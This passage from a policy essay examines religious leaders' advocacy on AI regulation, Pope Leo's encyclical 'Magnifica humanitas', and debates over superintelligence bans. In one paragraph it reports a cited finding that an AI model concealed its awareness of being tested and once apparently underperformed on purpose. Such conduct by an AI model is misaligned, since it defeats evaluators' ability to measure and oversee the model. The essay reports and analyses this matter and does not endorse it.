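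The National Association of Evangelicals published its own statement alongside the letter, adding the argument that people, not machines, bear the image of God and that technology must serve human dignity. The statement also gave readers a link to write to Congress, the kind of next step that many religious projects on AI lack.

Neither text mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The letter lists protections for children, workers and victims of fake intimate images, and says that Congress should neither "halt progress nor unleash chaos". AI safety groups could still welcome the letter for opposing the moratorium, but a senator who read only the letter would not learn that anyone considers the most powerful models dangerous.

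On 1 July, eight days after the letter, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### Preemption since the vote

Republican lawmakers tried again within months, circulating new language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes.

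Forty-three faith leaders wrote to the same congressional leaders on 24 November. They called themselves the Word & Wisdom Coalition, a rough English translation of "Logos & Sofia". Their letter reused most of the June text but replaced the passage on broadband with a reminder of the 99–1 vote. The main change was in the signatories, who now included 19 rabbis, Latter-day Saint writers, a Buddhist group's representative and Mat Staver, who founded the conservative Christian legal organisation Liberty Counsel.

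Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot cancel those laws by itself.

In 2026 lawmakers began to offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. The table compares the 2025 moratorium with two of these drafts.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return |
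|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States stop enforcing most of them for ten years | None comparable |
| House draft, June 2026 | States' laws on AI development freeze for three years | Audits of leading AI developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides them | A duty of care for AI companies, and power to block unsafe models |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the House draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have written some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).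 One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate draft went further on safety. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it as a plan from negotiators, not a finished bill. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw more willingness to regulate but no quick path to a law. Later that month, 23 states asked Congress to act, warning of risks to national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,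 expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

These offers are harder for the religious coalition to respond to than the 2025 moratorium was. In its letters, the coalition supports both strong federal rules and state powers, but the Senate draft would remove state powers in exchange for strong federal rules. A signatory who fears superintelligence might accept that exchange, because the power to block unsafe models is close to what many AI safety advocates want, but someone who signed to protect a state law on chatbots and children might refuse. The coalition doesn't state in its letters which protections would justify losing state laws, so lawmakers can't tell from them what compromise it would accept.

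### How much credit religious leaders deserve

The moratorium would very probably have failed even without the June letter. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written against it in May, 17 Republican governors wrote against it in late June, and child-safety groups also opposed it. The governors and attorneys general stood to lose their own powers, and a Republican senator can't easily ignore a Republican governor from the same state.

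The size of the vote is also misleading, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The motives of the few Republicans whose opposition defeated it, above all Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, are more informative. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but abandoned it the day before the vote, saying that it could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Tennessee had recently passed a law against using AI to imitate singers' voices, which its music industry wanted to keep. Faith leaders had also argued for protecting children, but Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years before they wrote.

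Blackburn wasn't committed to every form of state regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that in early 2026 Blackburn released a large federal proposal whose full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

Religious leaders may still have made it easier for conservatives to oppose their party's leaders. The Faith Family Technology network wrote and circulated letters against preemption, and it communicated privately with the team behind *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Chow. *War Room* was a major voice on the right against the moratorium. If those contacts gave its hosts arguments or allies, the network's influence could have been larger than the list of signatures suggests. But nobody seems to have interviewed the senators and their staff about it, as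 Busby did for debt relief. There is even less evidence for the defence bill, because negotiators settled that in private, without a separate vote on preemption.

The network has a clearer claim to influence over another bill, Senator Josh Hawley's on AI companions. Chow reports that the network's policy working group shaped the final text. Helping to write a bill is easier to trace than changing votes, and this case suggests that religious groups may have most effect when they bring a lawmaker specific wording. But the bill protects children from chatbots and does not deal with loss of control.

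### Autonomous weapons

Twenty religious leaders wrote to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees in April 2026, according to Axios. They argued that because every great faith tradition treats the taking of a life as grave, the decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine".

The leaders also objected to the Defence Department's existing policy, which requires that autonomous systems let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment". They argued that this phrase is badly defined and that the Secretary of Defense can change the policy at any time without asking Congress. Congress could meet both objections by putting a clear rule into law, and Axios identified the annual defence bill as one way to do it.

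This letter comes closer than any other religious statement on AI to what worked for Jubilee 2000. It went to the few people who write the relevant bill, it addressed a specific weakness in current policy, and Congress had a deadline. Clergy are also used to arguing about killing. The downside is harder to judge, because military planners may believe that a rival with fully autonomous weapons would win.

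The letter followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to support autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The leaders therefore took a position that Anthropic also held. Religious opposition to autonomous weapons is much older than the dispute. The Vatican has spoken against them at the United Nations since 2013, according to *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026).

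### The Rome statement and the call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome signed an interfaith statement that directly addresses superintelligence, the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025). The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, told the Deseret News that AI is currently "the greatest threat to religious freedom".

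The statement gives five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. It also calls for independent evaluation of AI systems and tells believers not to worship AI. It says companies must not develop superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. This demand is much stronger than anything in the preemption letters, and Kim and Gabriel Salguero signed all three documents.

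Some signatories have put more emphasis on the principles than on the red line. The Ethics and Public Policy Center announced its leaders' signatures without mentioning superintelligence. Kim, in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, called the five principles "the moral architecture of the AI age" and wrote that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". A ban on superintelligence, even a temporary one, is a brake. In May 2026 leaders met again in Athens and reaffirmed the statement, which the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* also describes by its five principles. Companies can endorse accuracy and transparency at little cost, so a lawmaker who hears only about those will miss the demand that matters most for AI safety. (The National Association of Evangelicals has also called the document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics",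 the name of the Vatican's 2020 principles, which adds to the confusion.)

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in the same week. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions are nearly the same as those in the Rome statement. According to Richardson, Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders supported it, and one prominent signatory was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The wording is so similar that the two statements probably did not arise independently, though signatories may sincerely hold a view that someone else worded first.

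A July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders was separate from this religious effort, although the Deseret News mentioned it in its report on an AI summit of four large Protestant denominations in Nashville. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* confirms that the letter was "Pacing the Frontier" and that these groups signed it. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

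That letter could help religious advocates anyway. If a lawmaker doubts that a pastor can judge whether a technology is out of control, the pastor can now answer that over a thousand people in the industry share the concern. But an official who can hear the warning from developers has less need to hear it from clergy. The pastor can still add a judgement about whether it is right to take such a risk with other people's lives.

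### The G20 Interfaith Forum's proposals

The G20 Interfaith Forum brings religious groups together to advise the governments of the G20, a group of major economies. Its May 2026 draft paper is its first formal AI policy document with concrete recommendations. Richardson and two other lead writers prepared the draft for a meeting at Georgetown University and planned to revise it for the forum's October gathering in Salt Lake City.

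The paper makes four main recommendations to governments:

- They should account for AI's effects on freedom of religion or belief when they design AI policy.
- They should refuse AI personhood, meaning legal standing for an AI system as a person, and hold the companies that develop and deploy AI responsible for what it does.
- They should create a global task force on AI and children, and make companies show that systems are safe and beneficial for young people before wide release.
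- They should agree on an international standard with regulatory oversight, including a ban on autonomous weapons and free or much cheaper AI for poorer countries.

The second recommendation would keep a company from avoiding responsibility by blaming a system for harm that the company caused. The fourth also covers electronic waste, fair trade and working conditions, so a government could adopt a small part of it and say that it had listened.

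None of the recommendations would stop or delay superintelligence. This is surprising because one of the lead writers, William Jones, runs the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, and the paper describes the institute's call for a ban. The omission is some evidence that the institute does not control what its religious partners ask for. It may also reflect the paper's audience. The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and wanted policies to speed up AI development, so there was reason to leave a ban out of a paper meant to encourage dialogue with the Trump administration.

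International religious diplomacy has struggled to win support even for milder requests. The Article 18 Alliance, a group of 38 countries that promotes religious freedom, issued a statement in 2025 on AI and freedom of belief. Richardson reports that only 12 members signed it and that the United States did not.

The same people also appear repeatedly in these efforts. John Havens, another lead writer of the G20 paper, and David Zvi Kalman, who contributed to it, both signed the November letter on preemption. Such people connect groups that would otherwise have little contact, but because of this overlap, fewer leaders have become involved than the number of documents suggests.

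### The risk of becoming partisan

Pope Leo is the most prominent religious voice on AI, and opinion of him already depends heavily on political party. PRRI (2026) surveyed Americans about Leo and President Trump.

| Group | Favourable view of Leo | Favourable view of Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 56% | 34% |
| Democrats | 73% | 5% |
| Independents | 55% | 25% |
| Republicans | 47% | 79% |

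Baptist News Global reports that 41% of white evangelicals viewed Leo favourably, compared with 75% of white Catholics. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that 78% of US Catholics viewed him favourably, with a fairly small gap between Democrats (84%) and Republicans (72%), as The Dialog reports. But 39% of Catholic Republicans thought Leo had been too critical of Trump.

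These polls provide no evidence that Leo's views on AI caused the divide. A few days after the encyclical on AI appeared, he still had the highest net favourability of the public figures in one survey, at plus 37 points, according to OSV News' *Poll*. But Republicans who side with Trump against the pope on other subjects could start to treat AI regulation as the pope's cause, as may have happened with climate change after *Laudato si'*.

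So far, the coalitions on AI have crossed party lines. Staver signed the November letter alongside The Expectations Project, which campaigns for equality in education. Ryan Anderson, head of the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, signed the Rome statement with scholars from the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The evangelical leaders behind the May 2025 letter to Trump were close to him.

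These coalitions have done better than the Evangelical Climate Initiative did, but they have not yet faced a vote that would lose their members political friends. Evangelical leaders had Republican governors on their side when they opposed the moratorium, but they would be opposing a Republican president if they supported a federal power to block AI models. Even after Democrats take over Congress, most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so the coalitions will probably face such a vote over any serious federal law on the most advanced systems.

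## How the Catholic Church took up the risks of AI

Pope Leo can put his views on AI into official teaching for 1.4 billion Catholics and expect bishops to act on it. People worried about superintelligence therefore spent much of 2025 trying to reach the Vatican. In May 2026 Leo argued for slower AI development, stronger laws and independent oversight in an encyclical that never mentions superintelligence. By November the American bishops had an AI task force concerned mainly with workers and young people.

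### *Antiqua et nova*

*Antiqua et nova* appeared in January 2025, a little over three months before Leo's election. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote it under Pope Francis. It mainly discusses how AI differs from human intelligence, which it connects with having a body, living among other people and searching for truth. It argues that an AI system can perform tasks but can't think in this sense, and that only a human being can be morally responsible.

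*Antiqua et Nova* also mentions the possibilities that AI safety researchers care about most. It notes that some researchers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that some expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, and that others fear such systems could eclipse the human person. Its section on war reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity. It says this danger deserves serious attention but calls deliberate misuse by people the more pressing concern.

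Some news reports made the warning sound stronger. Agenzia SIR, an Italian Catholic news agency, wrote that AI poses an existential risk "for the Holy See", and Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) applied the term "existential risk" to autonomous weapons. The Vatican had attributed the fear to researchers without saying whether it agreed. Still, an official Church document had mentioned superintelligence and human extinction, so people who wanted the new pope to discuss them were asking him to continue what the Church had started.

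The Vatican's best-known adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti, advised Francis and helped to produce the Rome Call. In December 2025 he published an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, on how the Church thinks about superintelligence. In *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*, Wiaterek welcomed the article as an insider's view but wrote that many people in AI safety were still waiting impatiently for an official document.

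### The fraternity appeal

Benanti also coordinated the most direct request to Leo about superintelligence. It was made at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, a Vatican-sponsored event on 12–13 September 2025 with roundtables on several global problems (Religion News Service, 2025). One member of the AI group recalled in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*, published in the newsletter LeggeZero (2025), that the group met online for several weeks and then gathered in rooms belonging to St Peter's Basilica to write a joint text.

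The drafters included people with different worries about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both warned of human extinction, while Abeba Birhane is better known for studying harm that AI already does. Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, in *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, combined these concerns. They asked for universal ethical and legal standards and for a "right to live free from AI intrusion". The full appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, begins with the harm that AI is "already causing" and then sets out red lines, among them:

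- Nobody should build uncontrollable systems, and nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and clear public consent.
- AI systems should never make life-or-death decisions.
- The law should treat AI systems as objects and never as persons.
- Developers should have to submit to independent testing before and after they release a system.

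The conditions on superintelligence nearly match those in the Rome statement and the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, both from October. The shared wording therefore goes back at least to September, and to a group that included some of the world's best-known AI researchers.

The group called itself an independent roundtable, and meeting in the Vatican did not make its appeal Church teaching. When Leo spoke to participants in the wider event that Friday, he asked them to say "no" to war and "yes" to peace and fraternity. He had not answered the clear request he had received about superintelligence.

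### John-Clark Levin's network

John-Clark Levin asked the Vatican for something more modest than a ban. Levin is a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, the research lab of the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, and flew to Rome for a conference on AI ethics soon after Leo's election. According to Hart, in *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, Levin then assembled about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, who met online to plan how to interest the Vatican in AGI. (To "AGI-pill" someone is Silicon Valley slang for convincing them that AGI is possible and may come soon.)

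Levin wanted the Vatican to accept that AGI might arrive soon and to hold a formal scientific consultation about it, probably under one of the pontifical academies that advise the pope. Francis had sought scientific advice on climate change in a similar way. Levin thought AGI needed its own consultation because it would change far more than existing AI products do. Levin compared treating it as a branch of AI to studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny. The Church would reach its own conclusions, and Levin told Hart, "We're not trying to suggest theological innovations."

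This seems a sensible thing to ask of an institution that can't test AI models itself and has to rely on what companies and campaigners tell it. Wiaterek proposed a more open version, in which the Vatican would publish a request for evidence and keep updating the results until the pope's document came out. Teachers, former employees of AI companies and people in poorer countries could then contribute without travelling to Rome. Wiaterek accepts that companies would still withhold some information, but ignoring a public request from the pope could damage their reputations.

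Getting access was difficult. Levin estimated that the people comfortable in both Catholicism and AI safety "could probably fit in an elevator". Months into Leo's papacy, Levin still couldn't tell which advisers the pope trusted on AI. Levin did have some personal connections, since Leo had twice visited Levin's high school in California as head of the Augustinian order.

In November 2025 Levin returned to Rome for the Builders AI Forum, which supports people who develop AI products for the Church. Its workshops covered practical subjects such as healthcare and education, so Levin organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. More people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold. One seminar participant offered Levin a spare place at a group audience with Pope Leo later that week. But the Vatican merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, so Levin did not get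 to speak to Leo and instead gave a one-page letter to one of the pope's secretaries.

Hart's report is good evidence that some clergy were curious about AGI, but weak evidence that the network influenced anything. Levin said that everyone at the Vatican had been "quite receptive", but people can listen politely to a visitor without intending to act. His visit was also poorly timed to influence Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Vatican observers told Hart it was already an open secret that Leo was preparing one, and he signed it about six months after the visit.

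Levin feared that technology companies would win the Vatican over to a laxer view first, and said that they had been coming in large numbers to lobby. Hart found this credible but hard to verify, because the meetings are private. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved.

### Paragraphs 97 to 111 of *Magnifica humanitas*

Wiaterek had worried that the Church would move too slowly, noting that John XXIII's encyclical on nuclear weapons came out in 1963, about two decades after the Manhattan Project. Leo XIV moved much faster, signing *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, a year and a week after his election. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. The new encyclical came out on 25 May, and a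 co-founder of the AI company Anthropic attended the launch.

The main arguments about AI safety are in paragraphs 97 to 111, where Leo writes that developers have "cultivated" AI systems more than they have "built" them, and that people still understand these systems poorly. A programmer who writes ordinary software chooses its rules and can look them up later. The developer of a language model instead sets up a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve. The developer can read all of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. AI safety researchers often make the same comparison, because people cannot be sure that a system has the right goals if they cannot read them.

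Leo also denies that AI systems have experiences or a conscience. He accepts that they may often surpass human intelligence "in speed and computational capacity" (Field, 2026, *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*), but says they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. His position continues the argument of *Antiqua et nova* and, like the G20 Interfaith Forum's rejection of AI personhood, keeps responsibility with people.

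But a machine with no inner life could still be dangerous. A virus has no experiences and can kill millions of people, and an AI system without a conscience could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A Catholic can therefore accept everything Leo says about the inner life of machines and still worry about losing control of them, if anything more so because they lack a conscience.

Leo then argues for slower development, laws and independent oversight. These depend on one another. Oversight is only useful if outsiders have time to examine a system before the company replaces it, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a slower pace probably requires a law. Leo asks governments to "establish adequate regulatory tools" but, as Field notes, endorses no specific proposal. He doesn't say how long a delay should last or which systems it should cover.

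Leo's criticism of alignment is the most original part of the passage for AI safety. He objects that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. Suppose a company's model does exactly what the company's rules say, and banks, schools and governments use it for millions of decisions. The people affected have not agreed to the rules and may not even know them, and better alignment only makes the company's control more reliable.

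Many AI safety researchers share this fear, and it is a good reason not to treat alignment as the whole of AI safety. There is also the opposite danger, that training doesn't work as the developers intended and nobody's values govern the system. Giving the public a vote on the values wouldn't help with that. Leo's own remark that people understand these systems poorly suggests that developers don't yet know how to give a system the values they want. But he doesn't make the connection, and someone who read only his objection might conclude that the remaining question is whose values to use. Independent oversight would help with both problems, since inspectors could check who wrote the rules and whether the model follows them.

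The passage also contains the encyclical's best-known phrase, that people must "disarm" AI. ACS Technologies (2026), which sells software to churches, quotes Leo's explanation that this means freeing AI from military, economic and cognitive competition, and rejecting the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". Leo adds that disarming AI doesn't mean rejecting technology. The idea resembles a common complaint in AI safety, that companies and countries take risks because they fear coming second. Disarming AI faces the same practical difficulty as the nuclear freeze, since rivals would have to act together.

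### What AI safety researchers did not get

Field reports that the encyclical makes "no mention whatsoever of AGI or superintelligence". Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, was surprised by this and also found no explicit mention of catastrophic risks, including extinction. Leo does raise loss of control in connection with war. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning about weapons that are "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". He also speaks of preventing technology "from dominating humanity", which in context reads more naturally as a warning about people who use technical power to dominate others than as one about an AI takeover.

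The table compares the main requests with what the Vatican had done by the end of November 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge that AGI may be possible | Levin's network | *Antiqua et nova* had discussed the idea, but the encyclical leaves it out |
| Hold a scientific consultation on AGI | Levin's network | No public sign of one, though the Vatican has a new commission on AI |
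| Oppose superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Fraternity appeal | Not in the encyclical |
| Require independent testing | Fraternity appeal | Leo supports independent oversight in general terms |
| Keep life-or-death decisions away from AI | Fraternity appeal | Leo warns about autonomous weapons |

According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), Leo created the commission the day after he signed the encyclical, and the seven Vatican institutions in it take turns coordinating it. The commission may turn out to be important, since it could run the consultation that Levin wanted, but it could also spend its time on how Vatican offices use chatbots.

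It is unclear why Leo left superintelligence out. The reason may be doctrinal, since a Church that denies that machines think may find it awkward to discuss machines that think better than people. But *Antiqua et nova* denies that AI thinks and discusses superintelligence anyway, so doctrine did not force Leo's choice. He may have wanted to concentrate on people whom AI already affects, which is how some of the encyclical's defenders read it. He may also have avoided forecasts about technology because popes write encyclicals to last, and such forecasts can look foolish within a few years.

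The omission matters most to advocates who want a ban. They can cite Leo for much of their argument, but they still have to persuade a Catholic audience that a system beyond human control is possible and could arrive soon. Levin had asked the Vatican to investigate this claim.

### Supporters and critics

Reactions to the encyclical did not follow the usual division between people who want more AI regulation and people who want less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Field he was glad the encyclical criticised AI companies and wished it had criticised them more. He also wanted it to take AGI and superintelligence "more seriously".

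Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a similar complaint from the pro-technology right. He thought Leo was too fond of "traditional academia/civil society talking points" and paid too little attention to where AI is heading. Kokotajlo and Ball disagree about much, but both thought the pope had underestimated the technology. Ball objected in particular to Leo's denial that AI "really thinks" or "really learns". That criticism is fair if Leo meant that AI will remain weak, but much less fair if he was only describing what happens inside it.

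Other readers thought the critics wanted the wrong kind of document. Sister Susan Francois, of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, told Field that the encyclical is about "protecting the human person in the age of AI" rather than AI as such. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, expects elected leaders to deal with AGI and doesn't need the pope to. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's US faith liaison, called it "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders". The encyclical doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, which Boyd's institute wants, so his response was generous. It was probably also practical, since the institute needs Catholic allies and has little to gain from criticising the pope. Within a month, its religious partnerships team had convened computer scientists, clergy of several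 faiths and policy specialists in Washington to discuss the encyclical, as Vish and Khan describe.

Some Catholics had hoped the encyclical would go further. Four days after Leo signed it, but before it was published, a writer in the Jesuit magazine America (2026) argued that it had to address what the newest systems were already doing. The article cited Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. In about 29% of safety evaluations, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested without saying so, and in one case it apparently underperformed on purpose. Such evidence could have connected Leo's point about the poor understanding of AI to the risk of losing control of it.

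Catholics who work on AI were mostly pleased. The National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'* (2026) reports that they praised Leo's use of established Catholic principles, including subsidiarity, the idea that larger authorities should leave decisions to smaller ones that can handle them. Subsidiarity gives Catholics a reason to defend state AI laws against federal preemption. It also lets a higher authority act when lower ones can't handle a problem. This may be the better guide for superintelligence, since no diocese or state could control it alone.

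Others were less comfortable with a pope taking positions on such subjects. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* describes a symposium where the philosopher Joshua Hochschild said the encyclical tries to "ratify" social teaching as part of the Church's mission, which not every Catholic accepts. Participants also noted that Leo questions traditional teaching on just war because of changes in technology. Catholics could dispute that more than anything he wrote about alignment.

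The encyclical also attracted people outside the Church, including young atheists, as Fauria (2026) reported in *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*. Members of President Trump's Cabinet had mixed reactions, according to the Weirton Daily Times (2026). The newspaper also compared Leo's warnings with an earlier Elon University poll of 1,005 Americans, in which more than half expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities, such as empathy and deep thinking, over the next ten years. Because many Americans already shared some of his concerns, later polls that show agreement with Leo will not by themselves prove that he persuaded anyone.

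### Measuring the encyclical's effect

No published survey seems to have compared Catholics' views on AI before and after the encyclical. Two surveys could provide a starting point. In one, ACS Technologies questioned 1,500 people in March 2026, two months before the encyclical's release, and 21% of the responses, or about 315, came from Catholics. Its questions about AI concerned use in churches, so the answers are of little help in judging opinion on superintelligence.

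The sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan recently surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans and included several questions on how they use and view AI, according to the Catholic University of America. He welcomed the encyclical's "careful claims which are testable", though he thinks evidence of this kind can't settle its deepest concerns.

A survey needs a large sample to detect the encyclical's effect, which is likely to be small. After *Laudato si'*, the share of Catholics who called climate change a major moral issue rose by only five points. If someone repeated the ACS survey with another 315 Catholics, and opinion was fairly evenly divided, a change would have to reach about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Vaidyanathan's survey probably includes around 1,000 Catholics, which would lower the threshold to between four and five points. Interviewing the same people before and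 after this encyclical would work even better, but it is too late to do the first interviews.

### The American bishops' task force

The US bishops have responded to *Magnifica humanitas* in a more organised way than most of them did to *Laudato si'* in their diocesan columns. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas* page has study resources and a statement from Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president. In September 2026 the conference also had a new AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú, whose diocese of San Jose is in Silicon Valley.

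The bishops have met technology executives and political leaders, according to Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). At the conference's November meeting in Baltimore, Cantú said the task force would help lobby lawmakers for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". The word "development" is significant because rules on development could reach a company training a dangerous model it has not released, while rules on use could cover a school's chatbot or an employer's hiring software.

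The task force also plans to monitor the effects of AI on jobs, advocate for workers, and become a clearinghouse for good practice and AI literacy, with particular attention to young people. One of its three academic consultants, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, wants to keep human beings at the centre of healthcare. Newsday's report mentions no plan concerning superintelligence or loss of control over AI.

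"We don't know much", Cantú said of the bishops in a video, "but we're learning quickly". Executives will arrive at these meetings knowing far more than the bishops. The Vatican has the same disadvantage, and a consultant who studies the most advanced systems could reduce it at little cost.

In Baltimore the bishops also changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions use. The conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". A strict reader could decide that this rules out any company trying to build superintelligence, and Catholic investors would then have to sell some of the largest technology stocks. A lenient reader might exclude only makers of sexual chatbots or autonomous weapons. Investors who sell all their shares in a company can't file resolutions there, so the bishops may achieve more through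 their promise to press companies to protect children and support workers who lose their jobs to automation.

Catholic hospitals may give the Church more influence over AI than its shareholdings do. They treat more than one in seven US patients each day. A hospital system could refuse to buy a medical product unless its supplier allowed independent testing of the AI model behind it. The bishops have not announced such a policy, and it would affect the most advanced AI models only where medical products run on them.

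Leo had argued for a slower pace in May 2026, and by November some of the AI companies he was criticising said they wanted one too. This gave the bishops an unusual opportunity to ask those companies what they would delay and for how long. Newsday's account of the Baltimore meeting mentions executives' warnings about AI's destructive potential but no response from the bishops to the calls for a slowdown.

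Cantú's task force was only about two months old in November, and there is no evidence yet of what its work will change in parishes or in Congress. The clearest test would be a bill, such as September's Senate draft, which offered to trade state AI laws for a federal power to block unsafe models. If the task force takes a position on that trade, Catholic legislators will learn which of the pope's concerns the bishops put first.

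## Religious advice to AI companies and the charge of ethics washing

While the American bishops were meeting technology executives to learn about AI, some AI companies were asking religious leaders for help with ethics. Religious leaders offer long experience in forming character and settling moral disputes, and in return they get access to the people who build the systems. The companies get advice and a better reputation, which they can keep even if they ignore the advice. Critics therefore suspect ethics washing, the use of ethical consultations or pledges to look responsible without accepting real constraints.

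In an Atlantic article summarised by Religion Watch, Elias Wachtel argues that the Catholic Church also stands to gain, because scandal and secularism have weakened its moral authority and advising Silicon Valley could restore some of it. Wachtel traces the relationship to 2016, when the Vatican invited technologists to what became the Minerva Dialogues, an annual closed-door conference in Rome. Meghan Sullivan of Notre Dame, who has attended, says that technology leaders treat Catholicism as a stand-in for the concerns of ordinary people. Consulting a few bishops and philosophers is a poor substitute for asking ordinary people directly.

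### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020, has six principles:

- **Transparency:** people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results.
- **Inclusion:** AI should take everyone's needs into account and benefit everyone.
- **Responsibility:** the people who design and deploy a system must answer for it.
- **Impartiality:** developers should not create biased systems or act on bias.
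- **Reliability:** systems should work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems should be secure and respect users' privacy.

Cisco and Salesforce later joined Microsoft and IBM as signatories, and Deseret News reports that Buddhist, Jewish and Islamic leaders have signed too. Signing is voluntary, and the document provides for no inspections. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

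The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) calls the Rome Call "a gold standard of best AI practices". This praise describes the Call's reputation, and there seems to be no published study of whether it changed what any signatory built or sold. Such a study would be difficult because the companies had already made similar promises. By 2018, Microsoft had published six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These match the Vatican's six almost one for one, so Microsoft could sign without making new written commitments.

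The Rome Call also offers little to AI safety in the strict sense. Its reliability principle comes closest, but a signatory could satisfy all six principles as written and still try to build a superintelligence.

Philip Larrey, a Catholic priest and philosopher at Boston College, has spent years pressing technology leaders on these subjects. He told Deseret News that some companies won't meet him and that the discussions he does get rarely reach practical steps. He asked of general principles, "Who's going to take it into practice?" Larrey signed the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause development of the most powerful systems for six months, but they didn't pause.

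### Who advised Anthropic

Anthropic has asked for advice on something more specific, the constitution it uses to train Claude. This long document describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Religious readers can therefore comment on wording that affects an actual product.

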